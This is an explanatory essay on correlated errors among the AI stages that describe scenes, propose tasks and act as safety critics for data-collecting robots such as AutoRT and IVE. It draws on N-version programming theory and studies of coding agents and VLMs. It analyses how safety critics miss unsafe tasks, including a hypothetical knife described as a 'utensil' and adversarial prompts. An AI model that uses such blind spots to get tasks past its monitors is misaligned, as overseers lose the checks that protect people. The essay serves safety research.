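# Shared errors when one model family sees, proposes and vets a robot's tasks

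## How a robot proposes and vets its own tasks

Robots that learn by example need recordings of robot arms reaching, grasping and wiping, including many failed attempts. These usually come from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot by remote control, so an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time. Autonomous data collection moves part of that work to the robot. Several research groups now let foundation models, which are large models with broad training on text or images, choose what the robot should try next. The scene describer is a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and produces text. It describes the camera image in words. The task proposer is a large language model (LLM), which takes and produces only text. It lists tasks that suit the scene. A model acting as the safety critic then removes the tasks that look dangerous or impossible.

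The critic is meant to catch mistakes from the earlier stages, but it helps less if it tends to go wrong on the same cases. Suppose two friends each check the same basket of foraged mushrooms. If one of them keeps a poisonous mushroom, that is a miss, because the check accepted something it should have rejected. If she throws out an edible one, that is a false rejection, which wastes food but harms nobody. A poisonous mushroom that both friends keep is a joint miss. If each friend misses one poisonous mushroom in ten and their mistakes are independent, about one in a hundred will be a joint miss. But if both learned from a field guide with the wrong photograph for one species, they will keep the same mushrooms, and the second check will remove very little. Shared errors are errors that two checks make on the same cases more often than they would if their mistakes were independent.

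How much a robot's critic resembles the second friend depends on how much of its model, instructions and information it shares with the earlier stages. Outsiders can best answer that question for Google DeepMind's AutoRT, because *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) includes the prompts. The system also remains a standard example. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) uses it to illustrate autonomous data collection, with a VLM that describes the scene and a language model that proposes and filters tasks.

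### One AutoRT episode

The robot is an arm on a wheeled base, with a camera on its head. At the start of each episode, the software uses a map of the building to sample a point near some objects, and the robot drives there. The software also draws one of three collection methods for the episode.

- In teleoperation, a person does the task by remote control.
- Scripted picking is a short program that lowers the gripper onto a named object and lifts it.
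- RT-2 is a learned policy that turns images and an instruction into arm movements.

The odds that the software draws teleoperation depend mostly on how many people are present. If one person supervises three robots, it draws teleoperation less than a third of the time.

The camera image then goes to the VLM, which returns a description of the scene and the names of five objects in it. In the paper's example, the objects are soap, a napkin, a snack, a cloth and a sponge. From then until the arm moves, every stage that chooses or vets the task works on text.

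The LLM then writes a list of tasks, following a prompt that varies with the collection method. For teleoperation, it is told to write ten tasks that need dexterity and creativity, and to avoid "boring pick and place". For RT-2, it is also told to write ten, but only from a handful of patterns, such as opening a drawer or placing a bottle upright. For scripted picking, it is told to write three, each made of the word "pick" and an object.

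The critic then assigns each proposal to one of the three collection methods or rejects it with a reason. Ahn and colleagues call this step affordance filtering, where an affordance is something a given robot can do with a given object. In the worked example, the critic assigns two of the five proposals to teleoperation and two to RT-2, and rejects the last because it needs two arms. The software had drawn teleoperation for this episode, so the final choice is between the two teleoperation proposals.

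The choice among accepted tasks is random and doesn't account for risk, so a bad task that passes vetting is as likely to reach the arm as any other. The robot or its operator attempts the chosen task, the software scores how much the recording differs from earlier ones, and the cycle starts again. Scripted picking happens to have one more filter, because the program looks up the named object's position and ends the episode if it finds nothing. This prevents attempts on objects that aren't there, but it doesn't catch an object that is there under the wrong name.

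### The rules in the prompt

The proposer and the critic both work under a list of written rules that the software adds to the prompt, which Ahn and colleagues call a robot constitution. The LLM was not trained on these rules or fine-tuned for the job.

The foundational rules adapt Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics. The first reads "A robot may not injure a human being". The developers left out Asimov's clause about harm through inaction because they did not want to bias such a limited robot. They also swapped the other two laws, so that protecting itself ranks above obeying people, reasoning that robots currently need more protection from people's requests than the other way round.

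Safety rules exclude tasks that involve humans, animals or other living things, sharp objects such as knives, and electrical objects such as computers. Embodiment rules cover the robot's physical limits. This robot should not lift anything heavier than a book, and it should not try to open a bottle because it has only one arm. An optional guidance rule adds a human instruction for the session, such as to collect gardening tasks.

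A model needs different knowledge to apply different kinds of rule. It can often apply the one-arm rule from the wording of a task alone, because peeling a banana takes two hands wherever it is done. To tell whether a task involves a person, it has to know who is there. The wording only partly settles how heavy an object is, since a box may be empty or full.

The paper's main text says the safety rules also discourage handling fragile objects, but the rules in the appendix do not mention this. The developers may have used more than one version. The printed prompts are still the best evidence of what each stage received, though they may not match those used throughout the seven-month deployment.

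### What each stage receives

| Stage | Camera image | Scene description | Object list | Constitution | Other input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene describer | Yes | Produces it | Produces it | No sign of it | None reported |
| Proposer, for teleoperation or RT-2 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Request for ten tasks that suit the method |
| Proposer, for scripted picking | No | No | Yes | Yes | Request for three "pick" tasks |
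| Safety critic | No | No | No | Yes | The proposed tasks, the collection methods, 14 worked examples |

The last row matters most. The critic's prompt, as printed, contains the rules, a summary of what each collection method can do, some examples, and the proposals as plain text. It does not include the image, the scene description, or the list of objects.

Five of the 14 examples end in rejection, all for reasons the critic can work out from the words alone: a new jug for the water cooler is too heavy, a door is too heavy, peeling a banana takes two hands, picking up a person might hurt them, and a shadow is not a real object. One accepted example is an instruction to pour out the kettle "you are holding", which the sample answer turns into watering the plants by teleoperation. The critic cannot check whether the robot is holding a kettle or whether there is a plant.

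One of the proposals that Ahn and colleagues list as typical output is to move a tripod further from a person. This wording shows that someone is nearby, and a critic could reject the task on those grounds. If the proposer had written only "move the tripod", the critic would have had no information about the person and no reason to apply the rule about humans. The critic can therefore catch a proposal whose wording shows that it breaks a rule, but not one that breaks a rule because of something in the room that the proposer didn't mention.

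The prompt also gives the robot competing aims. It first defines the robot's role as performing as many useful office tasks as it can, then lists grounds for refusal. Ahn and colleagues regard a false rejection as the less serious mistake, which seems right when the only loss is one task out of ten. Even so, the critic accepted 14 of the 31 tasks in their sample that it should have rejected.

### Which models AutoRT shares

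AutoRT, as published, used a VLM to describe each scene and a separate LLM to propose tasks, so no single model did the seeing, proposing and vetting. The VLM could be replaced. Ahn and colleagues compared two, PaLI and FlexCap, both from Google researchers. They ran each on 70 scenes with the same LLM prompts and measured how varied the resulting tasks were.

The proposer and the critic are harder to identify. The paper does not name the LLM. It calls the critic "another prompted LLM", which could mean a second model, but also compares the step to self-reflection, in which a model critiques its own output. The public announcement, Google DeepMind's *Shaping the future of advanced robotics* (2024), describes a single LLM that suggests the tasks and then acts as decision-maker. The natural reading is that one LLM fills both roles under different prompts, though nobody outside the project can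 confirm this.

Here, a model family is a group of models that share a developer, an architecture, a base model or much of their training. The definition is loose because any of these can give two models the same blind spot, and models can share them to different degrees. AutoRT's proposer and critic probably have identical weights. The describer and the LLM may share only a developer, and even that is a guess because the LLM is unnamed.

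Besides models, the stages share rules and information. The proposer and the critic are given the same constitution, word for word, so a hazard that the rules leave out is missing from both prompts. All the critic's information about the room comes from the describer by way of the proposer. A critic model from a different company would still receive the same rules and the same secondhand information.

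### The scale of collection

AutoRT ran for seven months in four office buildings and produced about 77,000 episodes with more than 6,650 distinct instructions. It used 53 robots according to the paper, or 52 according to Google DeepMind's announcement, with a little over 20 active at the peak. One person watched three to five mobile robots at a time, or up to eight stationary ones.

Scripted picking produced 73,293 episodes, human teleoperation 3,060 and RT-2 936. Teleoperation succeeded 82% of the time, the picking script 21% and RT-2 4.7%. RT-2 ran in rooms quite unlike its training data, and the team used it less often because of its low success rate.

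Together with the table of inputs, these counts show that about 95% of the episodes came from scripted picking, the method whose proposer received the least information. If the printed prompts are the ones the fleet used, the LLM's only description of the scene in those episodes was a short list of nouns. This was probably less serious than it sounds, because a pick task leaves little room for invention. All 14 of the critic's misses in the paper's sample came from teleoperation, where the prompt pushes for complicated tasks and a human operator checks each task before doing it. The other methods had safeguards too, including supervisors and force limits on the joints. Still, an error by the describer would matter most in scripted picking, where a wrong noun reaches the critic with no surrounding description that might contradict it.

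### Systems that use one model throughout

Since AutoRT, VLMs have improved enough that a separate text-only model is no longer the obvious choice for planning, and some newer systems give every role to one model. The clearest case is IVE, which Lee, Ekpo and colleagues built for tabletop robots (*Imagine, Verify, Execute*, 2025). It uses OpenAI's GPT-4o as describer, proposer and critic.

IVE's describer turns the camera image into a scene graph, a list of objects and which ones touch or rest on which. Its proposer receives that graph and two camera views, along with past actions and similar graphs from earlier in the session. It returns a plan and a second graph showing the arrangement the plan should produce. The critic, which Lee and colleagues call the verifier, receives the same two views, the plan, the intended graph and a history of earlier graphs and actions. It predicts what the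 plan would do, compares that with the intended result, and answers yes or no. If the answer is no, the proposer receives the reason and tries again, whereas AutoRT only drops the task.

IVE uses GPT-4o as both describer and verifier, but its verifier, unlike AutoRT's critic, sees the image. If the describer leaves a glass out of the graph, the verifier could still notice it, though whatever made GPT-4o overlook the glass once may make it overlook the glass again. AutoRT's critic probably runs on a different model from its describer, but without an image it can't check the description against the scene. Neither paper measures which arrangement lets more errors through.

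IVE's verifier also covers a narrower range of problems than AutoRT's critic. It checks whether a stack will topple or the gripper can reach, but it has no constitution, and so no rule about people or blades. The describer may use only object names from a list in its prompt. This guards against invented objects, but a hand that strays onto the table can't appear in the graph. When Lee and colleagues tested IVE without the verifier, the variety of scenes it explored fell slightly. They did not count unsafe plans with and without the verifier, so the paper doesn't report how often the verifier misses them. They also ran IVE on other VLMs, but report no version in which one model checks another's plans.

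*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) goes further and merges the stages, using one prompt to one VLM for nearly everything. A robot arm played unsupervised with objects on a table for up to eight hours, to collect video for training a model of physical interactions. The VLM receives the current camera image and checks whether any object has left a taped square. If one has, it writes an instruction to move the object back; otherwise it makes up a short task. It produces no written description of the scene that a person could inspect, and no second call reviews the task. Limits on each joint restrain the arm whatever the VLM writes, which may well be enough with blocks, towels and plush toys on a fixed table. The prompt also tells the VLM to ignore anything that is not on the table. This keeps it on topic, but in a busier room it would also make the VLM ignore people standing around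 the table.

Other designs keep the stages apart and differ in what the checking stage receives.

- In *ExploreVLM* (2025) a person supplies the goal. A perception module reduces the image to a graph of objects and positions, and a planner writes a plan from the graph and then reviews it, so the plan rests on a summary much as AutoRT's proposals do.
- *RoboGene* (2026) describes LLM-based evaluators that criticise each proposed task before another LLM step revises it. One of them checks whether the task suits the robot's body, and another whether it stays within the permitted objects and skills.
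- The verifier in *SkillWeaver* (2026) has by far the richest input, with images, object positions and contact data from before and after each step. It judges whether the robot completed the step safely, which means that the verdict comes after the movement.

Commercial models have moved the same way. Google's *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* presents that model as a robot's "high level brain" and says it has become better at refusing to generate plans that exceed limits such as the robot's payload. AutoRT used a written rule and a separate critic to rule on weight, whereas here the planner itself is supposed to decline. For version 1.6, released in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) lists visual understanding, task planning and success detection (judging afterwards whether the robot did what it set out to do) as one model's specialities. Parada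 (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced the newest action model in the line in November 2026. According to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, the platform pairs it with an embodied-reasoning model that plans from instructions and camera video.

A company that builds a robot on these components can still add a critic from elsewhere, but convenience discourages this. *Tether* (2026), a system in which a robot practises household-style tasks by itself, originally used two tests of success. A VLM judged the outcome, and a separate routine looked for a matching point between the final images of a human demonstration and the robot's attempt. An attempt counted as a success only if it passed both tests, so the second test caught some failures that the VLM had judged to be successes. Once Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 was available, the developers relied on its answer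 alone.

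## Why two checks can fail on the same cases

When Tether dropped its second test of success, it accepted every failed attempt that the VLM would pass but the matching routine would have rejected. The two tests' separate error rates are not enough to calculate how many such failures there were, because the number also depends on how often both tests were wrong about the same attempt.

A critic's value depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the other checks, and that number is missing. In Ahn and colleagues' sample, AutoRT's critic missed 14 of 31 bad tasks, or 45%. Suppose the team had added a second critic with the same miss rate. About 20% of the bad tasks would have got past both critics if their mistakes were independent, and 45% if their mistakes were identical.

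### The probability of a joint miss

Let p and q be the shares of unsafe tasks that checks A and B miss. The checks are independent if B is equally likely to miss an unsafe task whether or not A missed it. Their joint miss rate is then p times q, as in the mushroom example.

But some tasks are harder to judge than others. Almost any critic would reject "throw the knife at the visitor", while a critic that sees only text would probably miss the danger in "move the tripod" when someone is standing behind it. So each unsafe case x has its own miss probabilities, a(x) for check A and b(x) for check B. These can lie between 0 and 1 because a language model usually picks its words partly at random. If a check always gives the same answer to the same case, its miss probability for that case is either 0 or 1. The overall rates p and q are the averages of a(x) and b(x) over the unsafe cases the robot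 is likely to meet.

Once the case is fixed, treat whatever randomness remains in the two checks as separate. They then both miss case x with probability a(x)b(x), and the joint miss rate is the average of this product over all cases, written E[a(x)b(x)]. The covariance of a and b is the average of (a(x) − p)(b(x) − q). Multiplying out the brackets gives E[a(x)b(x)] − pq, and therefore:

joint miss rate = E[a(x)b(x)] = pq + Cov(a, b)

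The covariance is positive if B tends to miss the cases that A tends to miss. It is zero if their weak spots are unrelated, and negative if B is strong where A is weak. When two checks are built alike, a(x) and b(x) are the same function, and the covariance becomes the variance of that function, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case:

joint miss rate = p² + Var(a)

Under this derivation, the checks can share errors without communicating or copying each other. Two separate runs of one model will do so because the same cases are hard for both. The derivation requires x to cover everything that affects both checks. If a smeared lens can cause errors in both checks, the smear has to count as part of the case.

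Suppose each check misses 10% of unsafe tasks overall, but both miss 90% of the same hard tenth and only about 1.1% of the rest. Out of 1,000 unsafe tasks, 100 are hard. Check A misses 90 of those and about 10 of the other 900. Check B then catches 9 of the 90 hard tasks and nearly all of the 10 others, so about 81 tasks get past both. The joint miss rate is about 8.1%, but it would be 1% if the checks' errors were independent.

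Check B catches 90% of all 1,000 unsafe tasks but only 19 of the 100 that check A let through, because A has already removed most of the tasks that B is good at catching. Adding more checks of the same kind would help slowly. Ten of them would still let through about 3.5% of unsafe tasks, whereas they would let through one in ten billion if their errors were independent. In the extreme case, both checks always miss the same tasks and always catch the rest, so the second check removes nothing more.

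### Eckhardt and Lee's model, and its extension

The formula for checks built alike comes from software engineering. In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a voter outputs the majority result. Engineers hoped that separate teams would make unrelated mistakes. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out the conditions under which they would.

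Eckhardt and Lee imagined a population of programmers who could each have written the program, and defined a function giving, for each input, the proportion of them whose version would fail on it. This function is the same as a(x). The versions of two programmers picked at random will on average fail independently only if that proportion is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee thought this unlikely in most applications, and that seems right, since it would mean that no input is harder than any other.

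Their illustration uses two coins, each of which lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 that independence would give. The difference arises because the coins share the same condition, even though they do not affect each other.

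Assuming that versions fail independently overstates the benefit of voting, and the error grows quickly when failures are rare and concentrated on a few inputs. Eckhardt and Lee had no data on real difficulty, so they made up a distribution they considered reasonable. In it, no version fails on about 99% of inputs, between 1% and 10% of versions fail on each of the others, and the average failure rate is 2 in 10,000. A majority vote among five versions then cuts failures by a factor of about a hundred, compared with more than 100,000 if failures were independent. Bringing the failure rate below one in a billion takes seventeen versions, rather than the five that would be enough under independence.

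In this model every programmer comes from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the versions come from different development methods, each with its own difficulty function. This gives the more general formula with the covariance, under which two versions can fail together less often than if their failures were independent. Suppose check A misses 18% of one half of the unsafe tasks and 2% of the other half, and check B has the opposite pattern. Each misses 10% overall, but their joint miss rate is 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%, about a third of the 1% expected under independence.

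Two checks get that result only if the cases that are hard for one are easy for the other, and using different people or products doesn't ensure this. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, distinguish leaving teams free in the hope that they will differ from forcing them to differ by imposing different tools or methods. They also describe functional diversity, where subsystems work on different principles and take different inputs, as when an aircraft estimates altitude with instruments that rely on different physics. For a robot, a critic from another company that reads the same task text is closer to the first approach, while a critic that uses a different sensor is closer to functional diversity.

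Even if the covariance stays positive, there is a limit to how badly two checks built by different methods can do. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes Eckhardt and Lee's result as the worst case in the wider model. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a mixed pair has no more joint misses than two checks built by whichever method does worse when paired with itself. If one method is better than the other, the mixed pair may still have more joint misses than two checks built by the better method.

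### A veto or a vote

So far, a task has counted as missed only if every check missed it. This is right when any one check can veto a task. AutoRT works this way, since the proposer has to suggest a task, the critic has to accept it, and the operator has to agree if the task is teleoperated.

A veto suits a system that can safely do nothing. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two early examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs stayed too far apart, leaving the aircraft to backup procedures. In railway control around Gothenburg, the signals turned red if two programs disagreed. Eckhardt and Lee studied majority votes because they had in mind software such as flight control, which they assumed had no safe state to fall back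 on and so had to produce an answer. A robot collecting data can usually skip a task and try another.

The table compares the two arrangements when each check misses 10% of unsafe tasks and wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable ones. The third column uses the hard tenth from the worked example.

| Arrangement | Misses, if independent | Misses, with a hard tenth | False rejections, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
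| One check | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two checks, either can veto | 1% | 8.1% | 19% |
| Three checks, any can veto | 0.1% | 7.3% | 27.1% |
| Three checks, majority vote | 2.8% | 9.8% | 2.8% |

Adding a check with a veto can only remove tasks from those already accepted, so it can never raise the number of misses or lower the number of false rejections. With two checks, the share of acceptable tasks lost is the sum of their false rejection rates minus the share that both reject. Shared errors therefore reduce the number of acceptable tasks lost, but they also make the second check less likely to catch unsafe tasks that the first one missed. If each check wrongly rejects 10% of acceptable tasks, the loss is 19% when their errors are independent and 10% when they reject exactly the same tasks.

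A majority vote keeps false rejections down, but it does badly on cases that most voters get wrong. On the hard tenth, where each check misses 90%, a vote among three misses about 97%. Eckhardt and Lee showed that such cases can make redundancy harmful. If 60% of all possible versions fail on some set of inputs and none fail elsewhere, every extra pair of voters makes a wrong majority more likely. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to divide different methods among the versions for certain systems that need only one version to work, as a veto does when a task is unsafe. For votes that need two out of three, they found no simple rule that avoids assumptions nobody can verify in practice.

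### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The formulas hold for any kind of check, but the size of the covariance has to be measured. Several researchers have measured it for computer programs, which offer an analogy for robot vetting but not evidence about it. A program's output is right or wrong by a fixed standard, whereas people can disagree about whether a task is safe. The programs also receive the full problem, which AutoRT's critic does not.

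In their 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine to write a program for a simplified anti-missile system. The program takes simulated radar points, tests fifteen geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. The 27 accepted programs then ran on a million random cases, and the researchers compared every output with that of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

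Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the cases. But on 1,255 cases, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 126 such cases, a figure derived from the paper's test statistic. On two cases, eight programs failed at once.

The faults help explain why. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. These are natural mistakes for anyone who attempts the problem, so separating the students did not prevent them. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, all the shared faults appeared at both universities. About half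 of all faults involved two or more programs, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several with other programs.

Knight and Leveson advised against relying on N-version programming in systems where failure could endanger lives until more evidence was available, but they did not claim that it never works. They objected to calculating reliability as though the versions failed independently.

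### The same problem for coding agents

Forty years later, for *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents. A coding agent is a language model inside software that lets it write, run and correct programs. The researchers tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, drawn from five agent systems, 23 models and three languages (Pascal, Python and Rust). Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran those programs on a million random inputs.

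Of these programs, 27 never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, and the expected number would be 115.36 if they failed independently. The observed number is 3.7 times the expected one, compared with about ten times for the students. This is weak evidence that agents are more diverse than people, because the expected number depends heavily on how often the worst programs fail. Ron and colleagues also looked at one language at a time and counted 419 joint failures in each. If the programs had failed independently, the expected numbers would have been about 24 for Python, 5 for Rust and 3 for Pascal.

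Much of the overlap comes from a single mistake. Two of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle will hold them, and these programs gave the wrong answer.

Changing the agent or the language did little to remove this overlap. Among pairs of programs that both failed at least once, 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%) and 81 of the 146 pairs in different languages (55%). These counts imply that 16 of the 21 programs that ever failed did so on the same set of inputs. The agent systems mostly ran models from different developers, so changing the agent usually changed the model family too. Ron and colleagues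 do not report the effect of changing the model alone.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused the students' mistakes, because they had rewritten it after another institute's experiment exposed ambiguities in an earlier version. The circle fault supports Knight and Leveson's view, since the condition is clear and the programs got the geometry wrong. A different fault supports Ron and colleagues. The specification doesn't settle which of two equivalent angles a program should compare, and rounding makes the answers differ in borderline cases. Rewriting a rule can fix an ambiguity, but it won't help when a check applies a clear rule incorrectly.

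Redundancy still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 possible groups of three programs and counted a failure whenever at least two members of a group failed on the same input. Groups averaged 130.99 failures per million inputs, compared with 387.44 for single programs. The share with no failures was 68% for groups and 56% for single programs.

A good part of this gain came from outvoting one very bad program. It failed 10,469 times, more than half of all the failures by single programs, and without it the mean for single programs would have been about 173. Littlewood and colleagues had described diversity as insurance against a version that turns out unusually unreliable, and the vote worked that way here. Voting offered no protection when two members of a group shared the circle mistake, because they outvoted the third, and the worst groups failed 419 times. A system that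 stopped whenever its programs disagreed would have needed only one correct member to catch these cases. None of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so anyone who had picked one of them would not have needed the vote.

These results cover a single problem, with only one program for each combination of agent, model and language. Another run would probably give different counts.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

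Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues reached a similar result in a broader study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (July 2026). They had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages and with three styles of prompt. They kept the programs that passed three basic tests, then ran them on ten ordinary tests per problem and about twenty edge cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size. For each pair of programs, they compared the number of shared failures with the number expected if each program's failures fell on random tests.

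On ordinary tests, about 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected. On edge cases, the figure was 72%, and the average excess was also larger. This is worrying for safety checks because people most want a second opinion on unusual cases.

Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much majority voting improved accuracy. They counted a program or a group as correct on a problem only if it passed every test. On average, single programs were correct 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%. These gains are 43% and 44% of what independent errors would have produced. When all the programs in a group came from the same model, the shares fell to 27% and 24%.

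The choice of model mattered more than anything else varied in the study. With groups of three, using different models raised the share of the possible gain from 27% to 44%, using different languages raised it from 37% to 44%, and using different prompts raised it only from 41% to 44%. The small effect of the prompt matters here because AutoRT's proposer and critic probably use the same model with different prompts. However, all three prompts in the study were for writing a program, while a critic's prompt is for judging something already written, so changing the prompt could have a larger effect in a robot.

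Results also varied widely around the averages. Programs from GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair of models with the least correlated failures, achieved 59% of the possible gain in groups of three and 69% in groups of five. For one pair of weaker models, groups of five did worse than single programs did on average.

Nogueira and colleagues calculated the number of shared failures expected by chance as if every test were equally hard, which they acknowledge is untrue. This assumption bears directly on Eckhardt and Lee's argument, because some of the excess may come from tests that would trip up any programmer rather than from similarities between the models. The cause of a shared failure makes no difference to predicting joint misses or to the damage they do, but it matters a good deal for choosing a remedy. A different model can help with a blind spot peculiar to one family, but not with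 a case that is hard for everyone. Nogueira and colleagues reduced the problem by analysing edge cases separately, but difficulty can also vary within each group of tests.

They also read about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that failures which look different can have the same cause. On one problem, 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most shared the mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, and ignoring how its contents were arranged. Low overlap on a particular set of tests may therefore overstate how different two checks are.

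No combination of models beat the best single one. GPT-OSS alone was correct 98% of the time, and groups that combined it with GPT-4.1-mini were correct 97% of the time. Nogueira and colleagues recommend testing the strongest single model before paying for several, which is good advice for a vote, because weaker members can overrule a stronger one. With a veto, adding a weaker check cannot increase misses, and a weaker second check may be better than a stronger one if its mistakes differ from the first check's. Suppose the first check misses 10% of unsafe tasks. If the second misses only 5%, all of which the first also misses, the joint miss rate is 5%. If the second instead misses 20%, independently of the first, the joint rate is 2%.

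## When every stage relies on one description of the scene

A second critic helps most when its mistakes differ from the first one's. That is hard to achieve in AutoRT when the mistakes are about what is in the room, because neither the proposer nor the critic receives the image.

If a critic works from the describer's text and has nothing to compare it with, it inherits any errors in that text. Replacing the critic with another company's model can't correct them. A different model may help when the critic receives the image itself but misreads it as the describer did.

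### Why no text-only critic can correct the description

Suppose a drawer in one kitchen holds a spoon and a drawer in another holds a knife. The describer calls each of them a "utensil", and in both kitchens the proposer writes "pick utensil". The critic receives this text, along with rules and examples that are the same everywhere. Let g be the probability that it accepts the task. This has to be the same number in both kitchens, because everything that could affect the critic's answer is the same. Accepting the task is a miss if the object is a knife, and rejecting it is a false rejection if the object is a spoon. Therefore:

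miss probability with the knife + false rejection probability with the spoon = g + (1 − g) = 1

A critic that could tell the two kitchens apart perfectly would reduce this sum to 0. A critic that tosses a coin has a sum of 1, and so does every critic that reads only the text. The proof depends only on what the critic reads, so it holds for models of any family or size, for a panel of models, and for a person given the same text.

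Suppose the robot encounters 100 drawers, 80 holding spoons and 20 holding knives, and the describer calls the contents of each "a utensil". A critic that always accepts misses all 20 knives, and one that always rejects loses all 80 spoon tasks. A critic that accepts at random half the time misses 10 knives and loses 40 spoon tasks on average. Adding a second such critic, with a veto, reduces the missed knives to 5 but raises the lost spoon tasks to 60. The pair rejects more tasks than one critic does, but is no better at telling knives from spoons.

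Strict vetting may still be worthwhile. A model from another family might treat the word "utensil" as suspicious and reject every task that contains it, which would be reasonable if the robot can easily try something else. But treating every vague noun this way would rule out many harmless tasks.

A describer that is only sometimes vague gives the critic slightly more information. Suppose it writes "knife" in 30% of its descriptions of the knife and "utensil" in the other 70%, and always writes "utensil" for the spoon. The critic can reject every task that mentions a knife. If it accepts "pick utensil" with probability g, it wrongly accepts a knife task with probability 0.7g and wrongly rejects a spoon task with probability 1 − g. These error rates sum to 1 − 0.3g, so no improvement to the critic can bring the total below 0.7.

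### A knife called a utensil

In AutoRT, only a few steps would separate this error from the robot arm. For scripted picking, the proposer receives only the list of objects, so "utensil" could easily become the task "pick utensil". The rule against sharp objects would not block the task, because nothing in "pick utensil" indicates a blade. The critic would probably assign the task to the picking script, which might well find the knife, since a knife is a utensil.

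This accident is hypothetical, but Ahn and colleagues did use "pick utensil" as one of twelve instructions for testing a robot policy retrained partly on AutoRT's data. They were measuring how well the policy picked things up from different heights, so the test isn't evidence about the critic. Other instructions were just as broad. "Pick office supplies" and "pick stationery" could both refer to a pair of scissors.

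The proposer also produced vague tasks during normal operation. One sample output, "Pick up the blue and yellow object", gives the critic two colours but doesn't identify the object. The describer was FlexCap, which Ahn and colleagues found more descriptive than the alternative, particularly about colour, but extra detail helps the critic only if it is relevant to a rule.

When the description names the hazard, the rule can work well. In one of the paper's adversarial examples, the scene contained scissors and a fire extinguisher, and a special prompt encouraged unsafe proposals. The critic with the constitution rejected all five of the printed proposals that mentioned the scissors, each time because they were sharp. If the describer had called the scissors "office supplies", the critic would not have had that reason to reject the tasks.

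Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that the link between the scene description and the language model may be an information bottleneck. They warn that hallucinated objects, unfamiliar environments and motion blur can cause failures that propagate through the system, but they did not measure how often this happened. During regular operation, staff removed objects that were unsafe for the robot to handle, so knives should have been rare.

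Using several descriptions may have made the problem less severe. For teleoperation and RT-2, the proposer's prompt introduces the scene text as five descriptions of the room. If four of them used "utensil" and one used "knife", the proposer could have used the more specific word. Several descriptions help when the describer's mistakes vary, but not when it makes the same mistake each time.

### Answers that barely depend on the object

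The proof does not apply to IVE, the tabletop system, because IVE sends the image to its critic. Whether the critic detects a knife missing from the description depends on how much the part of the image showing the knife affects the critic's answer.

*The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, 2026) tested this with six VLMs: three from the Qwen family, two from the LLaVA family, and Idefics3. The questions came from three benchmarks. POPE has questions about whether a given object is present, such as "Is there a spoon in the image?" MMVP has questions about basic visual features, and HallusionBench includes charts, diagrams and optical illusions.

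For each question, software picked out the main noun, and an object detector looked for the matching part of the image. Zhang blurred that region and compared the model's answers before and after. A VLM answers by giving a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If P(w) is the probability of token w with the clean image and Q(w) its probability with the blurred one, the sensitivity score is:

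sensitivity = Σ P(w) log [P(w) / Q(w)]

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is zero if blurring changes nothing. Zhang counts an answer as insensitive if it scores below 0.05. With natural logarithms, lowering the probability of "yes" from 90% to 78% would give a score of about 0.05, so an answer counted as insensitive can still shift a little.

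Between 40% and 97% of the questions were insensitive, depending on the model and the benchmark. The models still made some use of the images. In a check on 200 questions with one Qwen model, blurring the relevant region left about 42% of answers nearly unchanged, compared with only 6% when the whole image was blurred. The models may often have inferred the answer from an object's surroundings, or from what was still visible through the blur.

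The models also tended to be insensitive on the same questions. Zhang ranked the questions by sensitivity for each model and compared the rankings, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The correlation averaged 0.40 across all pairs of models, 0.51 for pairs from the same family and 0.37 for pairs from different families. The difference was smaller on POPE, whose questions are probably closest to those a robot's critic must answer, with averages of 0.59 for same-family pairs and 0.54 for different-family pairs.

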